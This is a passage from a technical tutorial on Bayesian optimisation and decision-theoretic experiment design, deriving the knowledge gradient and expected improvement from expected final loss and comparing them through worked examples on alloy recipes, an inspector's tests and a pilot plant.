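Scoring a query by the expected fall in H follows earlier rules that use Shannon entropy instead. By the definition of H, this score equals V(x), the value of information. An experimenter who measures uncertainty by the expected loss of the final choice will therefore make the same query whether the aim is to reduce uncertainty or to improve that choice.

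When one query remains, choosing the x with the highest α(x) minimizes the expected final loss under the tester's own beliefs. The tester will take the Bayes action after seeing the result, so the expected final loss of querying x is E_y[ H(p_y) ] = H(p) − α(x), and H(p) is the same for every x. When several queries remain, Neiswanger and colleagues choose each one by the same score, recomputed after each result updates the posterior. The proof then covers only the last query, and the score can fail on earlier ones, as it does with the inspector's worthless first scan.

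The guarantee also holds only for one particular loss. *Entropy search*, for example, scores a query by the expected fall in the Shannon entropy of a feature such as the location of the maximum. With one query left, it is optimal if the final action is to report a probability distribution for that location and the report is scored by log loss. A manufacturer who must put one alloy into production has a different loss and may need a different query.

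The ranking of queries can also change as beliefs change, even if the loss stays the same. With equal losses for both mistakes, the acid test is worth more than the scan when the probability of a flaw is 0.2, but at 0.5 the scan is worth more (0.20 against 0.15). Feldman (1972), in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, calls one experiment at least as informative as another, for a given uncertainty function, only if it leaves no more expected uncertainty than the other under every prior. By that definition, neither test is at least as informative as the other. But the inspector has only one current belief and can recompute the scores after each result.

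### From a measure of uncertainty back to a decision

Many experimenters choose a measure of uncertainty without having a final action in mind. DeGroot argues that they are still choosing a utility function, because every sufficiently regular measure of uncertainty arises from some decision problem.

With two states, we can recover the decision problem from the graph. A concave curve is the lower edge of its tangent lines, and each tangent can serve as the expected loss of one action because it is linear in the belief. Its heights at the two ends are that action's losses in the two states. For example, the tangent to the variance curve q(1 − q) at q = 0.2 has height 0.04 at q = 0, where the batch is certainly sound, and 0.64 at q = 1, where it is certainly flawed. These are 0.2² and 0.8², the squared errors from reporting a probability of 0.2. The tangent at any other point gives the squared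 errors from reporting that point's probability, so the curve alone is enough to recover the squared-error problem.

The general version uses *scoring rules*. A scoring rule penalises a forecaster who reported a distribution r by an amount s(r, θ) once θ is known. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster with belief p can minimise the expected penalty by reporting p. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) prove in *ACTION-BED* that uncertainty measures from proper scoring rules and expected losses from final actions are two ways of describing the same problems.

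The proof goes in both directions. Given a loss, suppose that a forecaster reports r, someone else takes the Bayes action a*(r) for that report, and the forecaster pays the loss:

s(r, θ) = ℓ( a*(r), θ ).

A false report can only lead to an action that is best for some other belief, so it cannot lower the forecaster's expected penalty, and the rule is proper. A false report may still leave the expected penalty unchanged. For example, if an inspector believes the probability of a flaw is 0.1 but reports 0.3, the batch is passed either way. Conversely, given a proper scoring rule, let the final action be the report and the loss be the penalty. The honest report is then a Bayes action, and the generalised entropy is an honest forecaster's expected penalty.

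Rossa and colleagues conclude that queries that minimise the expected posterior uncertainty under a proper scoring rule are optimal for every loss with the same generalised entropy, and that at least one such loss always exists. The result covers both single queries and plans for a whole sequence of them. It requires the relevant expectations to be finite and Bayes actions to exist. Rossa and colleagues use the version with an explicit loss mainly because it lets them train a rule for choosing queries and a rule for choosing final actions together.

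The converse also gives another way to state Blackwell's comparison of experiments. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* presents DeGroot's version, which says that the better experiment lowers every concave uncertainty by at least as much as the worse one. Since each of these uncertainties is the expected loss of some decision, this is equivalent to saying that the better experiment is at least as valuable under every loss.

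An uncertainty measure does not determine a unique decision. Frankel and Kamenica point out that Shannon entropy also arises when someone must choose a code for the possible states and wants the shortest average message, ignoring the rounding of message lengths to whole symbols. But they add that no decision with finite losses has Shannon entropy as its cost of uncertainty. The entropy curve becomes vertical as the belief approaches certainty, and the corresponding penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened. A manufacturer who picks a weak alloy loses a finite amount, so Shannon entropy cannot exactly measure what the manufacturer stands to lose, though it may still lead to good queries.

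### Measures of information that fit no fixed decision

Some plausible scores for a query cannot be written as prior uncertainty minus expected posterior uncertainty for any fixed measure of uncertainty. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) bases its definition of information on Blackwell's ranking, so a garbled experiment never counts as more informative than the original. Every expected fall in a concave measure of uncertainty meets this standard, and Ginebra shows that several measures of information that cannot be written as such a fall meet it too.

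One of his examples, for two states, is the average distance that the belief moves, which is 0.128 for one scan from q = 0.2. For that starting point, a suitable uncertainty function is a tent with its kink at 0.2. The inspector who assigns a loss of 4 to a missed flaw has this uncertainty function, and the scan's value of 0.32 is 2.5 times the average movement. But once the belief has moved, the kink would have to move with it, so a tester who always chose the query with the greatest average movement would be acting as if the final decision had changed after every result.

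The shifting kink also makes the total depend on the order of the tests. If the inspector scans the batch and then applies the acid test, the average movements of the two steps add up to 0.214. In the reverse order they add up to 0.191, although the inspector ends up with the same evidence. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure of the information in a piece of news corresponds to its value in some decision if and only if it has three properties: it is never negative, it is zero for news that leaves beliefs unchanged, and its expected total does not depend on the order of the news. No measure of distance in the strict mathematical sense has all three.

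The square of the movement does have them, as does the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each corresponds to a different measure of uncertainty. The average squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in variance, and the average divergence of the new belief from the old equals the expected fall in Shannon entropy. For the inspector, the divergence is 0.057 bits after a "sound" reading and 0.109 bits after a "flawed" one, which averages to 0.077. Entropy falls by 0.263 bits in the first case and rises by 0.228 in the second, so its average fall is also 0.077 bits. If an experimenter scored results by squared movement but measured uncertainty by Shannon entropy, the average score would not equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

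Ginebra also requires uncertainty to be greatest at an agreed state of ignorance, usually the one in which all possibilities are equally likely. Generalised entropy need not satisfy this. When a missed flaw costs 4, it peaks at 0.80 when the flaw probability is 0.2, and falls to 0.50 at even odds. The inspector knows less about the batch at even odds, but the decision to reject it is easier. The optimality of α does not depend on where H peaks, so the requirement does not affect which query to make. The mismatch is still a good reason not to equate high generalised entropy with ignorance about the world.

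## Knowledge gradient, when any design may be chosen at the end

If the manufacturer may produce any alloy at the end, whether or not it has cast that alloy, the action set 𝒜 contains every design. With the loss −f(a), the general score α(x) then becomes the *knowledge gradient*, or KG. Neiswanger and colleagues prove this in a few lines:

α(x) = min over a of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D ] − E_y[ min over a of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D, y ] ]

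= min over a of ( −μ(a) ) − E_y[ min over a of ( −μ′(a) ) ]

= −max over a of μ(a) + E_y[ max over a of μ′(a) ]

= E_y[ max μ′ ] − max μ = KG(x).

The proof replaces each expected loss with the negative of a posterior mean (μ before the query, μ′ after it). The smallest of these negatives is minus the largest mean, so KG is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean.

The average of μ′(a) over a query's possible results is μ(a), so no query raises any design's mean on average. The maximum of the means can still rise on average, because the tester chooses a design after seeing the result.

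The derivation assumes that the tester is risk-neutral and willing to choose an untested design. Frazier considers it reasonable to insist on a tested design when observations are exact and the tester is highly risk-averse. But he points out that there is less reason to insist when observations are noisy, because even a tested design's true value remains uncertain.

### The three designs again

One query changes all the posterior means together, and a single random number determines all the changes. Let

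Z = ( y − μ(x) ) / √( k(x, x) + s² )

be the surprise in the result, measured in standard deviations. Before the query, Z has a standard normal distribution. The updating formula for the mean then becomes

μ′(a) = μ(a) + b(a) Z, where b(a) = k(a, x) / √( k(x, x) + s² ).

Plotted against Z, each design's new mean is a straight line with height μ(a) at Z = 0 and slope b(a).

In the example with designs A, B and C, beliefs about the designs are independent, so a query moves only the tested design's mean. Let g be the gap between that mean and the highest mean among the other designs. The tester's choice changes only if the result closes the gap, which requires a surprise of more than g/b standard deviations in one direction. We therefore need the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds a number c, counting zero when it falls short:

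G(c) = E[ max(Z − c, 0) ] = φ(c) − c Φ(−c).

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability that Z is below t. G falls from 0.399 at c = 0 to 0.083 at c = 1 and 0.008 at c = 2. When only one mean moves, KG = b · G(g/b).

| Query | Gap g | Slope b | Chance of a changed choice | Average gain if it changes | KG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, exact | 0.3 | 0.30 | 16% | 0.16 | 0.025 |
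| C, exact | 0.6 | 1.00 | 27% | 0.62 | 0.169 |
| C, noise variance 1 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 20% | 0.39 | 0.078 |

The tester should use the last query on C, even though it has the lowest mean of the three. Testing B, which currently has the highest mean, helps only if B turns out to be worth less than 1.0, in which case the tester switches to A. That is fairly unlikely, and switching would gain little. C's value would have to differ more from its mean to change the choice, but it is so uncertain that it could turn out much higher than B's. An exact test of C provides about 85 per cent of the value of perfect information about all three designs.

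Noise with variance 1 reduces the slope for C, because the tester then attributes half of any difference between the result and its expected value to measurement error. The value of testing C falls by more than half but is still three times that of an exact test of B. The two tests would be equally valuable if the noise variance on C were about 3.3.

### A test of a design that nobody would choose

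A firm is deciding whether to build a full-size chemical plant, P. The value of P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the firm cannot test P without building it. Doing nothing, option R, is worth exactly 0. The firm can test a pilot plant, Q, whose value has standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9 with the value of P. The firm could also choose Q at the end, but Q is so small that its mean value is −5.

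An exact test of Q gives the three options these new means:

R: 0

P: 0.9 Z

Q: −5 + Z

Q could overtake P only if Z exceeded 50, which will never happen in practice. The firm will build P if Z is positive and do nothing if Z is negative, so the test is worth 0.9 × G(0) = 0.359. Learning the value of P exactly would be worth 0.399, so the pilot plant provides nine tenths of this.

The test is valuable only for what it shows about P. For example, if the pilot plant loses 4 instead of the expected 5, the mean of P rises to 0.9 and the firm should build the full-size plant. Q's own mean hardly matters, and the test would still be worth 0.359 if that mean were −50. A rule that counted only the chance that Q itself is good would give the test almost no value, since Q has less than one chance in three million of being worth more than 0.

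The calculation depends on the correlation of 0.9, which the firm must get from its model or from experience with earlier plants. If P and Q were in fact unrelated, the pilot test would give no information about P. The firm would still build P half the time, for an average return of 0, and would have wasted the query.

### Many correlated designs

When a query moves several means at once, we need the height of the highest line, averaged over Z. *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs* (Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik, 2009) gives an exact method for finitely many designs. It uses the *upper envelope* of the lines, which follows the highest line at each value of Z.

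Suppose the manufacturer is thinking of casting recipe 15. Recipe 12 has the highest mean at present. All figures are in megapascals.

| Recipe | Present mean | Slope if recipe 15 is tested |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 510 | 0 |
| 12 | 530 | 20 |
| 14 | 515 | 30 |
| 15 | 510 | 50 |

The lines are already in order of slope. The flattest line is the highest far to the left, where the result is very bad, and the steepest is the highest far to the right. The lines for recipes 7 and 12 cross at Z = −1. Recipe 14 overtakes recipe 12 only at Z = 1.5, but recipe 15 has already overtaken recipe 14 at Z = 0.25. Recipe 14 is therefore never the best choice, and the calculation can drop it. The lines for recipes 12 and 15 cross at Z = 0.67. The manufacturer will choose recipe 7 if Z is below −1, recipe 15 if Z is above 0.67, and recipe 12 otherwise.

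To average the height of the envelope, start with the line of the present favourite. Its average height is its present mean, because Z averages zero. To the right of Z = 0.67 the envelope rises above that line by 50 − 20 = 30 for each unit of Z, which adds 30 × G(0.67) to the average. To the left of Z = −1 it lies above the line by 20 for each unit, and by symmetry this adds 20 × G(1). The casting is worth

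KG = 20 × 0.083 + 30 × 0.151 = 6.2 megapascals.

In general, number the lines that remain on the envelope in order of slope, and let cᵢ be the value of Z at which line i crosses line i + 1. Then

KG(x) = Σᵢ ( bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ ) · G( |cᵢ| ), with cᵢ = ( μᵢ − μᵢ₊₁ ) / ( bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ ).

About a quarter of the value in the example, 1.7 of the 6.2 megapascals, comes from results that would lead the manufacturer to choose recipe 7, which it has already cast. A weak sample of recipe 15 would also lower the estimate for the similar recipe 12, leaving recipe 7 as the best choice. A strong sample would raise both estimates, which makes it harder for recipe 15 to overtake recipe 12. Correlation therefore reduces the value of this test, although it made the pilot plant worth testing. If the manufacturer ignored the correlations and assumed that only recipe 15's mean would move, it would value the casting at 11.5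 megapascals, almost twice the correct figure.

The formula also shows that KG is positive unless the query would move every mean by the same amount, because two lines with different slopes always cross. Unlike a reading of the inspector's scan, a normally distributed result has no upper or lower limit, so there is always some possible result that would change the decision, although its probability may be negligible.

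### The algorithm and its cost

For M designs, the calculation for one possible query x has four steps:

1. Compute the slope b(a) of every design from its covariance with x.
2. Sort the lines by slope. If two slopes are equal, keep only the line with the higher mean.
3. Go through the sorted lines, adding each one to the envelope. If the new line overtakes the last line on the envelope before that line has overtaken its own predecessor, remove the last line and check again.
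4. Add up the terms of the formula, one for each crossing that remains.

The sorting takes on the order of M log M operations. Building the envelope takes only about M more, since each line is added once and removed at most once. Scoring all M possible queries therefore takes on the order of M² log M operations. With 1,000 designs this is about ten million, which takes a computer very little time compared with the day needed to cast and break a sample.

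Frazier also describes a simpler way to calculate KG, by simulation. The computer draws a possible result y from the present beliefs, updates the means, finds the new maximum and subtracts the old one. It repeats this many times and averages the differences. For an exact test of C, a thousand repetitions would estimate the true value of 0.169 with a standard error of about 0.012. That is precise enough to rank C above B, but sampling error, which the exact method avoids, could easily put two queries of similar value in the wrong order.

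The number of designs is the main limitation. A recipe with two ingredients at 30 levels each gives 900 designs. Six ingredients at ten levels each give a million, and their covariance matrix has a trillion entries. Frazier therefore recommends the exact method only for problems with few dimensions. Continuous ranges of designs usually need the gradient methods that software also uses for other losses.

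### Testing next to the best design

With a continuous range of designs, KG can favour a query whose result is already fairly certain. In an example from Garnett, the best next query is very close to the best design tested so far. He explains that a second test beside the first reveals the slope of the function there. The function probably does not peak exactly at the tested design but rises to one side of it, and the second test shows which side.

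To see how large the effect is, suppose the covariance is exp(−d²/2), as before, the prior mean is 0 everywhere, and one exact test has returned 1.5. The tester can now make an exact test at distance 0.1 from the first design or at distance 5, where the first test has left beliefs almost unchanged.

| Distance of the new test | Mean there | Standard deviation there | KG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
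| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The nearby test will almost certainly return something between 1.2 and 1.8, yet it is worth about seven times as much as the distant one. If it returns 1.59, the highest posterior mean rises to 1.78, at a design about 0.5 away on the side of the new test. If it returns 1.39, the highest mean rises to 1.75, at a design about 0.5 away on the other side. Either way, the tester can then choose a better design, one that nobody has tested.

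This reasoning depends heavily on the model. Under this covariance, functions are very smooth, so the slope between two neighbouring designs is good evidence about designs five times as far away. The exactness of the test also helps. With noise, a difference of 0.1 between neighbours could easily be measurement error, and a test extremely close to the first would be worth almost nothing. A tester who doubts that the function is smooth or that the measurements are precise also has good reason to doubt the 0.22.

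Garnett also ran KG on a simulated function of one variable. After three initial observations, KG located the maximum on its 15th query, and its queries covered the range of designs fairly evenly. This was a single run on a function drawn from the same model that KG used, so it illustrates how KG behaves when the model is right but gives little evidence of how it performs otherwise.

### Origins

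According to Garnett, the one-step rule that Jonas Mockus proposed in 1972 was already the knowledge gradient, though not yet under that name, because Mockus allowed any design as the final choice. Other writers, including Frazier, credit Mockus with expected improvement. The confusion may arise partly because Mockus also worked with the Wiener process, a model of very jagged functions, for which the two rules coincide. Under that model, the posterior mean is a straight line between neighbouring exact observations, so its highest point is always at a tested design. Learning the local slope, which was so valuable in the smooth example, therefore does not help.

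In 1996, Shanti Gupta and Klaus Miescke studied the same one-step rule for a different problem, sampling from several normal populations and then selecting the one that seems to have the highest mean. They treated beliefs about the populations as independent. Frazier and Powell named the rule the knowledge gradient in 2007. They regarded the highest posterior mean as the amount of "knowledge" that the data provide about the maximum, and the expected change in it from one more measurement as a gradient. With Dayanik, they developed the rule for independent beliefs in a 2008 paper and extended it to correlated beliefs the following year.

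### Queries that compare two designs

Some queries ask a person to choose between two designs, x₁ and x₂, instead of returning a number. For example, someone trying two hearing aid settings can often say which sounds better but cannot give either a reliable score. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for KG in this case. Earlier work used approximations because beliefs about f are no longer normally distributed after such an answer.

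Their model assumes that the person compares f(x₁) with f(x₂) but makes a random error, which is normally distributed with variance 1. Let d = f(x₁) − f(x₂), v = √( Var[d] + 1 ) and τ = E[d] / v. The person prefers x₁ with probability Φ(τ), and the posterior mean of any design a after that answer is

μ(a) + [ φ(τ) / Φ(τ) ] · Cov[ f(a), d ] / v.

The proof uses the fact that the person prefers x₁ exactly when d plus the error is positive. Learning that a normal variable is positive changes the mean of any variable correlated with it by a known formula. If the person answers x₂, the same formula applies with the two designs swapped. The full posterior is complicated, but under the loss −f(a) the tester needs only its means.

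Since there are only two possible answers, KG is a sum of two terms less the present maximum:

KG(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁ preferred) · max μ′ after x₁ + P(x₂ preferred) · max μ′ after x₂ − max μ.

For the three designs in the running example, this gives the following values.

| Comparison | Highest mean if the first is preferred | Highest mean if the second is preferred | KG |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with C | 1.33 (B) | 1.45 (C) | 0.073 |
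| C with A | 1.36 (C) | 1.30 (B) | 0.026 |
| B with A | above 1.30 (B) | 1.21 (B) | 0 |

Comparing B with A is worth nothing, because B would still have the highest mean even if the person preferred A. As with the inspector's scan, neither answer could change the choice. Comparing B with C is worth almost as much as measuring C with noise variance 1, which was worth 0.078. If the person never made errors, comparing B with C would be worth 0.183, more than the 0.169 from an exact measurement of C. The exact measurement would leave B uncertain, while the error-free comparison would show which of the two is better.

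Wu and Gardner tested KG on six standard functions with two to seven variables. A simulated person answered the queries, and each method made 100 comparisons after an initial random set. At the lower of two noise levels, the person chose wrongly in 10 per cent of comparisons among the best 1 per cent of designs. Averaged over 20 runs at that level, KG beat random queries, a version of expected improvement and an approximation to KG called EUBO on every function except one. At the higher level, with 30 per cent errors, KG still did better than nearly all the alternatives. The version of expected improvement was competitive with EUBO and KG, although its designers had not adapted it to comparisons.

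EUBO scores a pair by the expected value of the better of its two designs, and choosing the pair with the highest score maximises KG if the person makes no errors. In a separate test on a function of two variables, Wu and Gardner used error-free answers but left the error variance in the KG formula at 1. After 50 queries, the design recommended under EUBO fell short of the true maximum by 0.0182, and the one recommended under KG by 0.0191. EUBO did slightly better because its queries compared designs very close to the estimated maximum. KG avoided such pairs because its formula treated the answers as mostly noise.

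## Expected improvement, when only a tested design may be chosen

Now suppose company rules allow the manufacturer to produce only an alloy it has already cast. The loss is still −f(a), but the action set shrinks from all designs to the tested ones. If observations are exact, the value of a query is its *expected improvement* (EI), which Frazier describes as the most commonly used acquisition function.

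### Deriving the rule

Let T be the set of designs tested so far. The tests were exact, so the tester knows the value of every design in T. The Bayes action is therefore the best design in T, called the *incumbent*. If its value is f*, the expected loss of acting now is −f*.

A query at x returns f(x) and adds x to the permitted actions. It doesn't change the values of the other tested designs, which the tester already knows. The tester will switch to x if f(x) is above f* and otherwise keep the incumbent, so the expected loss after the query is −E[ max( f*, f(x) ) ]. The fall in expected loss is

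EI(x) = E[ max( f*, f(x) ) ] − f* = E[ max( f(x) − f*, 0 ) ].

Under a Gaussian process, f(x) = μ(x) + σ(x) Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The design beats the incumbent when Z exceeds c = ( f* − μ(x) ) / σ(x), and it then does so by σ(x)(Z − c). Therefore

EI(x) = σ(x) ∫ (z − c) φ(z) dz, taken from c to infinity,

= σ(x) [ φ(c) − c Φ(−c) ].

The integral is easy because the derivative of φ(z) is −z φ(z). The bracket is the function G(c) from the formula for KG. In terms of u = −c, the result takes its more familiar form:

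EI(x) = ( μ(x) − f* ) Φ(u) + σ(x) φ(u), with u = ( μ(x) − f* ) / σ(x).

A small increase in μ(x) raises EI by Φ(u) times that increase, and a small increase in σ(x) raises it by φ(u) times that increase. Both factors are positive, so EI favours designs with high means or uncertain values. EI is zero at a design that the tester has already measured exactly.

The expected improvement formula in Frazier's tutorial has a misprint that affects the result when a design's mean is above f*. In that case, the argument of the last Φ should be negative. For design B, the printed formula gives 0.120 instead of the correct 0.325, which is enough to change the choice of query.

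The formula also needs an incumbent. Before the first test, the action set is empty, so the term for the loss of acting now is undefined. Garnett suggests dropping that term in this case, which leaves the prior mean as the score.

Frazier credits Mockus with the rule and says that Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch popularized it in 1998. They gave its closed form and called their algorithm Efficient Global Optimization.

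### Permission and information

One term of the difference uses T as the action set, and the other uses T together with x. Neiswanger and colleagues use both sets in their proof that EI is a special case of α. If the action set stayed fixed at T, every query would have zero value, because no result could change the known values of the designs in T.

A query therefore lets the tester choose x and also gives information about x. Permission alone would be worth max( μ(x) − f*, 0 ), since the tester would use it only if x had a higher mean than the incumbent. The rest of EI is the value of learning f(x) once x is permitted. With A as the incumbent at 1.0, the two parts for designs B and C are as follows.

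| Query | Permission | Information | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.325 |
| C | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

The tester should use the last query on B, mostly because testing B makes it eligible to be chosen. C would be the better query only if its standard deviation were above about 1.15.

B's EI of 0.325 is more than the 0.20 that perfect information is worth to a tester who may choose any design. This is possible because perfect information is an upper limit only when the permitted actions stay the same, and testing B adds it to the designs that may be chosen. Describing EI as a fall in uncertainty is therefore misleading, since most of B's score would remain even if the test returned no reading.

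### Two problems with the same beliefs

With the same beliefs about the three designs, KG is highest for testing C, at 0.169, compared with 0.025 for B. The next table gives the expected value of the design the tester finally chooses, for each query and action set.

| Last query | Only tested designs allowed | Any design allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.325 | 1.325 |
| C | 1.267 | 1.469 |

Each rule gives the better query for its own problem. Following KG would lose 0.058 when only tested designs are allowed, and following EI would lose 0.144 when any design is allowed.

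The two columns differ only after a test of C. If C tests poorly, a tester who may choose any design picks B, whose mean is 1.3, while a tester limited to tested designs picks A, whose value is 1.0. After a test of B, the only untested design is C, and its mean of 0.7 is below A's value, so being allowed to choose it makes no difference.

The rules differ here because an untested design has the highest mean. If B's mean were 0.9, A would be the fallback in both problems, and both rules would give scores of 0.267 for C and 0.076 for B.

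### What noise does to the formula

When observations are noisy, the tester never learns f(x) and must choose by the updated means. Neiswanger and colleagues still derive an EI formula for noisy data. Their proof treats the tester as knowing f when choosing the final action, then replaces f(x) with the reading y. Both steps are correct for exact observations. With noise, they give E[ max( y − f*, 0 ) ], where f* is now the highest posterior mean among the tested designs. This score is a common way to adapt EI to noise, but it is not the value of the query.

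Suppose the tester knows that a design is worth the same as the incumbent, f*, and can measure it with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The reading y can't change any belief, so the query is worth nothing. But because y is normally distributed around f*, the query's score is φ(0) = 0.399, which is higher than the score for an exact test of B or C.

This score also rises as the test gets noisier. For C, it rises from 0.267 with an exact test to 0.427 with noise variance 1, while the actual value of the query falls from 0.267 to 0.157. By Blackwell's theorem, the noisier test cannot be worth more than the exact one under any loss function.

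Frazier lists two other adaptations, which replace the reading with either the true value f(x) or the updated mean μ′(x). To compare them, suppose castings have a noise standard deviation of 10 megapascals. The manufacturer has cast recipe 7 four times and recipe 3 once. Its belief about recipe 7 has mean 510 and standard deviation 5, and its belief about recipe 3 has mean 508 and standard deviation 9. The beliefs are independent, and no other tested recipe comes close.

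| Next casting | Score from y | Score from f(x) | Score from μ′(x) | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe 7 again | 4.46 | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Recipe 3 again | 4.43 | 2.68 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Casting recipe 3 again is worth nearly seven times as much as casting recipe 7 again, but the score from y is slightly higher for recipe 7. The score from μ′(x) is right for recipe 3 but too high for recipe 7, because it counts a new mean below 510 as zero improvement, although a bad reading would lower the manufacturer's best mean below 510.

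Choosing the value to beat is also difficult. Some software uses the highest reading so far, which noise tends to inflate. If a tester reads ten equally good designs once each, with noise of standard deviation 1, the highest reading will be about 1.5 above their true value on average. A search that tries to beat this inflated value explores too much. Garnett reports that researchers disagree about the practice. Victor Picheny and colleagues (2013) called it naive and found that it performed poorly, while Vu Nguyen and colleagues (2017) called it standard and found that it performed best.

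Other repairs keep the exact formula and change the model. Forrester and colleagues (2006) fit a second, noise-free model to the posterior means at the tested designs, and Letham and colleagues (2019) average the exact formula over the possible true values there. Both methods assign zero to any repeated test, including the second casting of recipe 3. Deng Huang and colleagues (2006) consider that a defect, because repeating a test can show which design is best. Letham and colleagues reply that the extra exploration helps and that testing a neighbouring design also reduces the uncertainty. Garnett considers all these approximations reasonable when the noise is small but advises against them when it is large.

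### A version that allows for noise

We can avoid these repairs by returning to the expected loss of the final action. With T as before, the value of a noisy query at x is

E_y[ max over a in T ∪ {x} of μ′(a) ] − max over a in T of μ(a).

Frazier attributes this rule to Warren Scott and colleagues (2011) and argues that it is the most natural way to extend EI to noisy measurements. The rule still requires the final choice to be a tested design, and drops only the assumption that the tester knows what those designs are worth. It appears in the last column of the recipe table and reduces to ordinary EI when observations are exact.

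The calculation is longer than for exact EI because one reading can change the means of all the tested designs. The design with the second-highest mean may move into first place, and a bad reading may lower the highest mean, although the expected change in the highest mean is never negative. The upper-envelope method used for KG also works here, with one line for each tested design and one for x. After n tests, it takes on the order of n log n operations per query. KG needs a line for every design that the tester could choose, tested or not.

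Garnett describes the rule of Scott and colleagues slightly differently. In his account, x belongs to the action set in both terms, so the score equals the expression above minus max( μ(x) − max over a in T of μ(a), 0 ). This removes the value of gaining permission to choose x. With exact tests of the three designs, B's score falls from 0.325 to 0.025 while C's stays at 0.267, so C becomes the better query.

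Each version suits a different problem. If only tested designs may be chosen, testing a design also makes it available to choose, and the score should include the value of this. Scott and colleagues wanted an approximation to KG, which assumes that any design may be chosen. Their approximation is rough. It gives C a score of 0.267 instead of 0.169 because it ignores the option of falling back on B.

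### When the rules agree, and which score is larger

EI and KG are equal whenever the highest posterior mean is at a tested design both before the query and after every possible result. This always holds for the Wiener process (Brownian motion) if the observations are exact.

If beliefs about the designs are independent, KG can't exceed EI. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Exploration*, proves this for the problem of choosing among more options than anyone has time to try. He uses EI there as a simple upper limit on what one more trial can teach. Let v be the highest posterior mean over all designs, tested or not. A query at x changes only the mean of x, so the highest mean can rise by at most max( μ′(x) − v, 0 ). The updated mean μ′(x) is the average of f(x) given the result y. *Jensen's inequality* states that a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function,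 and max( t − v, 0 ) is convex in t. So for every result,

max( μ′(x) − v, 0 ) ≤ E[ max( f(x) − v, 0 ) | D, y ].

Averaging both sides over y gives

KG(x) ≤ E[ max( f(x) − v, 0 ) ].

The right side is EI with v as the value to beat. Ordinary EI instead uses the mean of the best tested design. That mean is at most v, so ordinary EI is at least as large as the right side, and the inequality still holds with ordinary EI in its place.

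For C, the value to beat is v = 1.3, and both sides equal 0.169 when the test is exact. With noise variance 1, KG falls to 0.078, but the right side stays at 0.169 because it is calculated as if the test revealed f(x) exactly. The two scores measure gains in different problems, so a higher score under one rule doesn't show which rule is better.

Osband stresses that the proof needs independence. When designs are correlated, testing one can raise the mean of another, and KG can be much larger than EI. The test of the pilot plant had a KG of 0.359, but its EI, with doing nothing as the incumbent, was less than one ten-millionth. Frazier describes a similar problem with approximate simulations that take less computation than the accurate one. An approximate run can't itself yield a better design on the accurate simulator, so applying EI directly gives it no value and leads the tester to run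 only the accurate simulation. Under KG, the approximate run can have value because of what it shows about the accurate results.

Correlation has the same effect between neighbouring designs. In the smooth example, with one exact test at 1.5, a second test at distance 0.1 had a KG of 0.22, but its EI is only 0.036. EI is highest, at 0.119, at a distance of about 0.7 on either side of the first test. Garnett explains that a tester who follows EI has to guess on which side the function rises, because only a good result at the tested design itself counts, whereas a tester who follows KG does not have to guess.

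Garnett also ran EI on the simulated function he used for KG. EI reached the maximum on the 19th query, four queries later than KG, and its first ten queries were all near a lower peak already visible in the starting data. One run isn't enough to establish which rule finds maxima faster. Frazier summarises a wider set of experiments and reports that KG has a small advantage when observations are exact, and a substantial one when noise is large or when much of a query's value comes from what it reveals about other designs.

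### Reasons to restrict the final choice

Under the tester's own beliefs, restricting the choice to tested designs can lower the expected value of the final design but never raise it. In the example, it lowers that value from 1.469 to 1.325, even with the best query for each problem. Someone who accepts the restriction must want something that these expected values don't include.

One possible reason for the restriction is that results must be verified. A manufacturer whose customers demand a test certificate cannot sell an alloy it has never cast, however good the model's prediction. The restriction is then part of the decision problem, and EI is the right one-step rule if tests are exact.

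Aversion to risk is a weaker reason for the restriction. The restriction rules out B, which has an 84 per cent chance of beating A, and many cautious people would accept that gamble. Garnett describes a more flexible method, which is to subtract a multiple of each design's standard deviation from its mean. A chooser using this method would prefer B to A only if the multiple is less than one. The restriction also gives little protection when tests are noisy, because a single poor measurement makes a design eligible.

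Michael Osborne and colleagues (2009) proposed a compromise that deals with this weakness. They allow any design, tested or not, whose posterior standard deviation is below a chosen limit. For the three designs, C is the best query when the limit is just above 0.3, which allows B without a test, but B becomes the best query when the limit is just below 0.3 and excludes it. With noisy tests, a design may need several measurements before it qualifies.

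Perhaps the best reason to impose the restriction voluntarily is that we distrust the model. Suppose the model overestimates B's mean but is right about everything else. A tester who may choose any design tests C and then, 73 per cent of the time, chooses B without discovering the error. A tester limited to tested designs tests B, sees its true value and keeps A if B is worse. The second tester does better on average only if the overestimate is more than about 0.6, twice the standard deviation that the model gives for B.

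An error of that size may be unlikely for a single design chosen in advance, but it is more likely when a tester may choose any of several thousand untested designs. The tester will pick the design with the highest predicted value, and if the model's errors vary in size across the range, the model is likely to overestimate that design.

### Querying by EI and then choosing any design

Garnett calls the highest posterior mean among tested designs the *simple reward* of a set of data, and the highest posterior mean over all designs its *global reward*. The version of EI that allows for noise is the expected increase in simple reward from one query, and KG is the expected increase in global reward.

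Simple reward and global reward can rank two searches differently. In one of Garnett's examples, five exact observations from one search all fall below the prior mean, but they imply that the function rises steeply towards an untested region. That search has the higher global reward, while another search, with a single observation somewhat above the prior mean, has the higher simple reward.

In practice, people often choose the final design separately from the query rule. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) says the most common practice is to recommend the design with the best observed result, but that the design with the best predicted mean may be preferable when data are noisy or sparse. Frazier's outline of the standard algorithm allows either choice, whatever acquisition function was used to choose the queries.

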